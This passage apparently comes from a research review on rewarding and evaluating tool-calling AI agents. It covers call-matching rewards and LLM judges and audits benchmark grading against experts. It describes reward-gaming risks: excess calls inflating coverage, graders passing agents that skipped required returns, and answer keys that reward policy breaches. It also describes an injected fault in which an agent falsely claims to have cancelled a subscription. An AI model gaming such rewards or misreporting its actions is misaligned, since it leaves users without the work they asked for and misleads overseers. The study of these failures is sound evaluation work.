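
A correctly formatted response earns 1 more. The order of calls within a response doesn't affect the match score.

Suppose the next reference call is a refund of $45 on order 4417. The highest possible match score is 4, with 1 point for the tool, 1 for the argument names and 2 for the values. A correct call gets a reward of 3. A $75 refund has one wrong value, so it scores 3 points and gets a reward of 1.5. If the agent makes the correct call twice in one response, the reward is still 3, because the formula compares sets of tool names and doesn't count the extra call.

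Qian and colleagues trained four small models on 4,000 examples. They split longer traces into single steps and gave the model the earlier conversation each time, so it practised choosing the next calls. Their tests included BFCL, which mostly scores calls, and Bamboogle, whose questions each require several facts. On Bamboogle, the models could search the web, and only their final answers counted.

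| Model | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn | Bamboogle answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% → 46.2% | 0.0% → 2.3% | 20.8% → 44.0% | 0.61 → 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% → 53.0% | 1.0% → 3.8% | 52.0% → 60.0% | 1.77 → 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% → 58.4% | 4.3% → 18.1% | 69.6% → 72.0% | 1.42 → 1.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% → 44.1% | 0.0% → 1.4% | 34.4% → 52.0% | 1.25 → 0.89 |

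The BFCL gains are partly to be expected, because the models were trained on a similar score. Bamboogle is the better test of success, and all four models improved on it, though the 7B model gained only 2.4 points. Learning to match calls evidently helped these models answer questions, but it helped much less in conversations with several turns, where three of the four models still succeeded less than 4% of the time.

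A higher reward in training didn't always mean better results, though. In one comparison, Qian and colleagues first taught the 3B model to copy 400 example responses and then trained it with the same reward. It earned higher rewards during training than the model that skipped the copying stage, but did worse on BFCL (46.4% against 53.0%), API-Bank (62.5% against 67.0%) and Bamboogle (56.8% against 60.0%). They suspect it had memorised the examples.

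*GDPO* (2026) and *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) still use the formula, with the same three scores and scale from −3 to 3. *MATCH* (2026) lists methods that change the design, some by varying the strictness of the matching during training and others by penalising excessive calls.

### Needless calls

Whether models trained this way learn to make needless calls depends on the model and the reward. BFCL includes requests that none of the available tools can help with, so the right response is to make no call. After the *ToolRL* training, scores on these requests rose from 56.0% to 84.9% for the 3B Qwen model and from 62.7% to 76.7% for the 7B Qwen model. Scores fell from 66.1% to 62.2% for the Llama model and from 82.5% to 56.4% for the smallest Qwen model.

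The smallest model's starting score was misleading because the model often avoided tools altogether. Before training, it also failed to make a call in more than half of the cases where a tool was relevant. But the form of the reward mattered too. When Qian and colleagues gave credit only if the whole set of calls matched exactly, this model correctly made no call in just 12.2% of the cases where no tool fitted.

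Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, argue that rewarding coverage alone encourages excess calls, because every extra call is another chance to match a required one. Their own reward gives credit for a required call only if it comes after the calls it depends on. It also sets a call budget:

budget = reference calls + half the reference calls, rounded up

penalty = α × (calls above the budget / budget)

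Here α controls the strength of the penalty. The refund task has four reference calls and a budget of six. An agent that looks up the order twice makes five calls and gets no penalty. An agent that calls all 20 of its tools exceeds the budget by 14 and gets a penalty of 2.3α. However, the penalty depends only on the number of calls, so an agent that issued a second refund instead of a second lookup would also get no penalty.

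Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models with this reward, which also covers valid calls, tool names and argument values. All four improved on τ²-bench, by 3.5 to 6.8 points, and reached success rates between 21.8% and 31.3%. Removing the flexible call budget lowered the aggregate score across three benchmarks by about 9 points, as did removing the reward for correct tool names. The budget therefore seems to have helped the models succeed more often as well as make fewer calls. The training data also included 1,122 examples in which the model should make no call, which probably also discouraged needless calls.

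Dixit and colleagues' penalty for unnecessary calculator use is milder because it stays at 0.2 however many calls the model makes. The model also gets a separate reward for a correct final answer.

### Learning a single path

A reward based on one reference can also discourage other good solutions. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B several times, changing only the reward. One reward depended only on the format and the final answer, and another was the *ToolRL* reward. Their own reward used no reference calls. It depended on whether the calls had a valid format, fit the tools' definitions, ran without errors and produced the right answer. They also tried it without the check that the calls run.

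| Calls needed | Answer only | Match to reference | TIER | TIER without the run check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 90.0% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 14.7% | 97.9% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 17.3% | 100% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 24.4% | 93.3% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Training with a reward for matching the reference calls worked for single calls but failed completely on tasks that needed five or six. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the reward penalised valid alternatives, which are more common in longer tasks. They cite the reward's wide fluctuations during training as evidence.

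The last column suggests a different explanation. Without the check that calls run, their own reward produced almost the same results as the reward for matching the reference, although it used no reference. The main problem may have been that neither reward reflected whether the model's calls worked. The match reward also did badly on tasks with only two calls, which usually have few alternative routes. And since the *ToolRL* formula ignores the order of calls within a response, swapping two independent calls should not lower the reward.

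The model was also capable of much more than it showed after this training. Without any training, it solved 50% of the six-call tasks when its prompt included three worked examples.

A more direct test would be to count the training runs that reached the right answer but received a low match reward. If there were many, the reward was training the model to avoid good solutions. Adding alternative routes to the reference would probably not have helped much if there were few.

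## Checking automatic scores against expert judgement

Researchers who compare call scores with task success usually assume that the benchmark labels success correctly. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested that assumption on four benchmarks. Three experts read the traces of 496 runs and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. Their decisions differed from the benchmark's labels in 92 runs (18.5%).

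| Benchmark | What decides success | Runs | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge of factual claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

LiveMCPBench, which gives agents large collections of tools from many servers, did worst. But the ranking isn't fair, because the team ran Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three benchmarks. An agent that solves tasks in unusual ways will expose more faults in an evaluator than one that solves them in the obvious way.

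The experts may also have made some of the errors. The review took 89 hours, or about 3.6 minutes per expert for each run if all three read every one. They resolved their disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. In a similar study for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, two experts reading the same run agreed about 89% of the time.

### Two wrong verdicts in τ²-bench

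Of the 11 disagreements in τ²-bench, eight were false negatives (correct runs that the benchmark marked as failed) and three were false positives (incorrect runs that it marked as passed). Vaghasiya and colleagues describe one example of each.

In the false negative, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The run failed because a text check looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. (The audit counts this as a retail task, though it plainly concerns flights.)

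This run would have scored 5/5 on coverage, matching the experts' judgement. Coverage doesn't measure whether $708 is correct, but when a failed run has full coverage, the developer has a reason to read the trace.

In the false positive, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the customer to a human colleague without making either return. The run passed because the benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database. Coverage would have caught this only if the list of required calls had included the return calls, and the benchmark's own list didn't. The task's author may have expected the agent to refuse the returns, which the audit's short description doesn't rule out.

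Other researchers have found many wrong answer keys in the same family of benchmarks. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's agent evaluation site, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The site's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page covers the other 26 and describes the faults in the excluded tasks, which include wrong passenger details and keys that require cancellations the airline's policy forbids. *SABER* (2025) cites, for example, retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. τ³-bench, the later version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, includes more than 75 task fixes.

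A key that requires a forbidden cancellation makes the coverage score, like the final-state check, reward the agent for breaking the policy.

### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, that follows their advice to run fixed checks first and use an LLM judge only for the rest. The agent may correct a failed call before the turn ends, and the benchmark records repaired successes separately.

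On 70 tasks with six models, Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). The tasks differ from those in the audit, so this doesn't show that Tool-Veritas would beat the other evaluators on the same runs, as the team acknowledges. The experts judged 365 of the 420 runs correct, so an evaluator that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time.

All 19 errors were false negatives, but they didn't affect every model equally. Tool-Veritas made none on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six on GPT-4o-mini. The gap between the two models was therefore 11 percentage points in its scores but only 3 in the experts' verdicts.

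### Evaluators locked to one path

The audit also lists "trajectory lock-in" among the faults of existing benchmarks, but doesn't define the term, count the cases or give an example. The term presumably means that an evaluator accepts only one path through a task. If so, this would be the most relevant fault for coverage and order scores.

The nearest evidence comes from BFCL, where 20 of the 25 failures in a set of 50 multi-turn tasks came from a mismatch between the actual and expected state. Some mismatches were harmless, such as a difference in punctuation, and in some runs the benchmark stopped the agent before it could correct an earlier step. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 were cases like these. The audit is good evidence that success verdicts can be wrong, but weak evidence about the drawbacks of requiring a fixed sequence.

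*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this more directly, though on a small scale. Its agent works at a refund desk much like the one in the kettle example, and must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund or escalate the case, and reply. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests, and a program that tests eight rules found no fault in 47 of the runs.

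Requiring the exact sequence failed 27 of those 47 runs. Allowing extra calls still failed 17, all because the agent escalated the case without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires that check before any money moves. Escalating a case doesn't move money, so skipping the check didn't breach the procedure. The 47 runs may still contain faults that the program can't detect.

The exact-sequence rule raised no false alarms on 100 scripted runs because the script follows the sequence the rule requires. A developer who tested the rule only on those runs would have thought it made no mistakes.

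### What LLM judges catch

An LLM judge that reads the whole trace could accept valid alternatives without needing a list of them, but its verdicts may be unstable. The 23 repeated evaluations on LiveMCPBench mentioned earlier had scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. That is close to the standard deviation of about 4.7 points expected if every task passed independently with a 69.4% chance.

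Not all of this variation comes from the judge. In each evaluation, the agent attempted the tasks again, an LLM wrote new grading criteria, and an LLM judge applied them. To measure the judge's share, researchers would have to grade the same stored traces repeatedly.

Mohammadi's experiment does use fixed traces. It adds one fault to each copy of a correct refund run, giving 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. One judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Another, running on the same model, was given every step and instructions to check each one. The table's last column follows from the fault definitions and wasn't part of the experiment.

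| Fault | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step-checking judge | Lowers coverage by name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% | Yes |
| Policy requested for an invented product | 34% | 100% | No |
| Refund without an eligibility check | 74% | 100% | Yes |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 76% | 100% | No |
| Agent stops before acting | 100% | 96% | Yes |
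| Invented promise in the reply | 50% | 18% | No |
| None (clean runs) | 33% | 0% | No |

The reply-only judge appears to catch three-quarters of the refunds issued without an eligibility check. But these refunds came with the same reply as the clean runs, so the judge flagged both versions equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

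This measure is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step-checking judge on the first four faults in the table. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged every clean one, so its high detection rate does not show that it can tell them apart.

The judge needs suitable instructions as well as the trace. In a later test, the judge saw every step but was asked only whether the reply gave a reason for concern. It flagged just 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

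The step-checking judge missed most invented promises. It caught all eight that offered a voucher, but only one of the other 42. Those 42 included a false statement that the agent had cancelled a subscription.

Coverage by name would catch three of the six faults, and five if it counted only successful calls with the right arguments. It would also be much faster than the step-checking judge, which took about ten seconds per run. But the judge did better on real agent runs, flagging only four of the 47 that the program had passed, while the rule that allowed extra calls flagged 17.

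However, the judge also missed a larger share of the faults in the real runs. The program had found 13 faulty runs, in all of which the agent stopped too early, and the judge flagged only six of them. In the same round of tests, the judge caught 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. Artificial faults are useful for comparing judges, but here they gave too high an estimate of how well this judge catches real ones.

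Rerunning the judges on the same traces with newer software changed 111 of the reply-only judge's 400 verdicts, but only eight of the step-checking judge's. An LLM judge's version and settings can therefore matter as much as an evaluation package's.

### Grading each step

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people one step at a time. Experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as +1 if the step helped, 0 if it made little difference and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each trace separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

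The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in thinking mode, matched 81.6% of the final labels. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of traces. Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely labelled too many steps as helpful and had the most trouble with neutral ones. This suggests that an LLM judge can't be relied on to determine whether a particular extra call was wasteful or a sensible precaution.

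The experts could see labels suggested by three LLMs, which might have made their own labels more similar to the judges' labels. A separate group relabelled 100 traces without suggestions and matched 84.1% of the original labels, so any such effect was probably modest.

The share of correct steps and precision can also mislead, because both can be high when an agent gives up early. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up before making further mistakes.

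### Scoring without a reference

The method in *Beyond the Final Answer* avoids comparing a trace with a reference. When the final answer is correct, an LLM picks the smallest set of tool results that supports it, and

efficiency = results needed for the answer / all results collected

Trace E, in which the agent looks up the order twice, would score 4/5. Trace A should score 4/4 in either order. The researchers tested this using traces with no needless calls that differed only in the order of the calls. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the average was 98.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An earlier method called PIPA, which checks whether each step is consistent with what came before, averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. (PIPA measures something slightly different, so it was at a disadvantage.)

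The paper's evidence bank also helped judges find needless calls that the researchers had inserted. Claude's accuracy rose from 86.1% to 94.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 55.7% to 70.5%. On a second dataset, Llama's accuracy rose even more, but Claude's fell slightly.

This method can replace a penalty for extra calls, but not a list of required checks. Trace C would score 3/3 even though the agent never read the policy. A required identity check could lower the score if the LLM labelled it as unnecessary for the answer.

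### Validating a score on a small sample

Developers can test a coverage or order score by having experts label a sample of runs. At the audit's pace, labelling 100 runs would take about 18 hours of expert time in total. Before labelling, the experts have to agree whether runs like trace B count as correct. Recording separate judgements on the result and the procedure is safest. At least two experts should label each run, without seeing the score or each other's labels.

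Suppose a shop does this for 100 randomly chosen runs of its refund agent. A run passes the automatic check if it contains all four calls and satisfies the three ordering constraints. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score: pass | 63 | 8 | 71 |
| Score: fail | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The score agrees with the experts on 63 + 12 = 75 runs. This sounds reasonable, but passing every run would have produced 80% agreement. The error rates are more informative:

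false-negative rate = 17 / 80 = 21%

false-positive rate = 8 / 20 = 40%

The score fails about a fifth of the correct runs and passes two-fifths of the incorrect ones. A failing score is also weak evidence of a fault, since 17 of the 29 runs it failed were correct.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the score and the experts had the same pass rates as they do now but their verdicts were independent, the verdicts would match on 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 62.6% of runs. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.626) / (1 − 0.626) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

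The adjustment for chance agreement can be large. Elkoussy and Perez compared an LLM judge with a program that checks whether the facts in an answer appear in the trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers. The counts for Tool-Veritas give a kappa of about 0.83, so its high agreement with experts isn't just a result of most runs being correct.

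Kappa still doesn't show which kind of error is more common. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts on 86% and 87% of runs, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.74. But Claude failed 27% of the correct runs and passed 4% of the incorrect ones, while Qwen failed 7% of the correct runs and passed 18% of the incorrect ones. Claude would be the safer choice for deciding whether to release a refund agent. Qwen might be better for training, where failing correct runs teaches the agent to avoid good solutions.

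Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The 40% false-positive rate in the invented example rests on only 20 incorrect runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. Reading only the failed runs would find no false positives, because a false positive is an incorrect run that passes. If few runs fail, experts can sample passing and failing runs separately and scale each result to the size of its group. For example, if 950 of 1,000 runs pass and experts find four incorrect runs in a sample of 50 passes, the estimate is 76 false positives.

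Studies should also report how well the experts agree with each other, because a score can't reliably match labels that the experts dispute. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports 88.0% agreement between an LLM and two people who labelled errors in traces, with a kappa of 0.54. The LLM agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with each other about which errors were present (an F1 of 0.61 against 0.55). Ambiguous cases should have their own category. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and a human rater, but counts ambiguous cases as agreement, which may have raised the figures.

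A second LLM can't replace the experts. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), two LLM judges graded tool choice, order and arguments, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.79. Both judges could still have made the same mistakes, and the paper says that a comparison with human ratings has yet to be done.

Reading the runs where the score and the experts disagree shows how to fix the score. Suppose that in 11 of the shop's 17 false negatives, the agent found the policy on a help page. Adding that route to the reference would cut the false-negative rate to 6/80, or 7.5%. If the eight false positives were refunds of the wrong amount, the shop would need to check the arguments or the final state. It should then test the revised score on new runs, because the changes were made to fit the old ones.

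The shop can also test the score with little effort by editing a few correct traces. Swapping the two look-ups should leave the score unchanged, while removing the eligibility check or moving it after the refund should lower it. If the shop is comparing two agents, the experts should label runs from both, because a score that fails more of one agent's correct runs can make equally good agents appear different.
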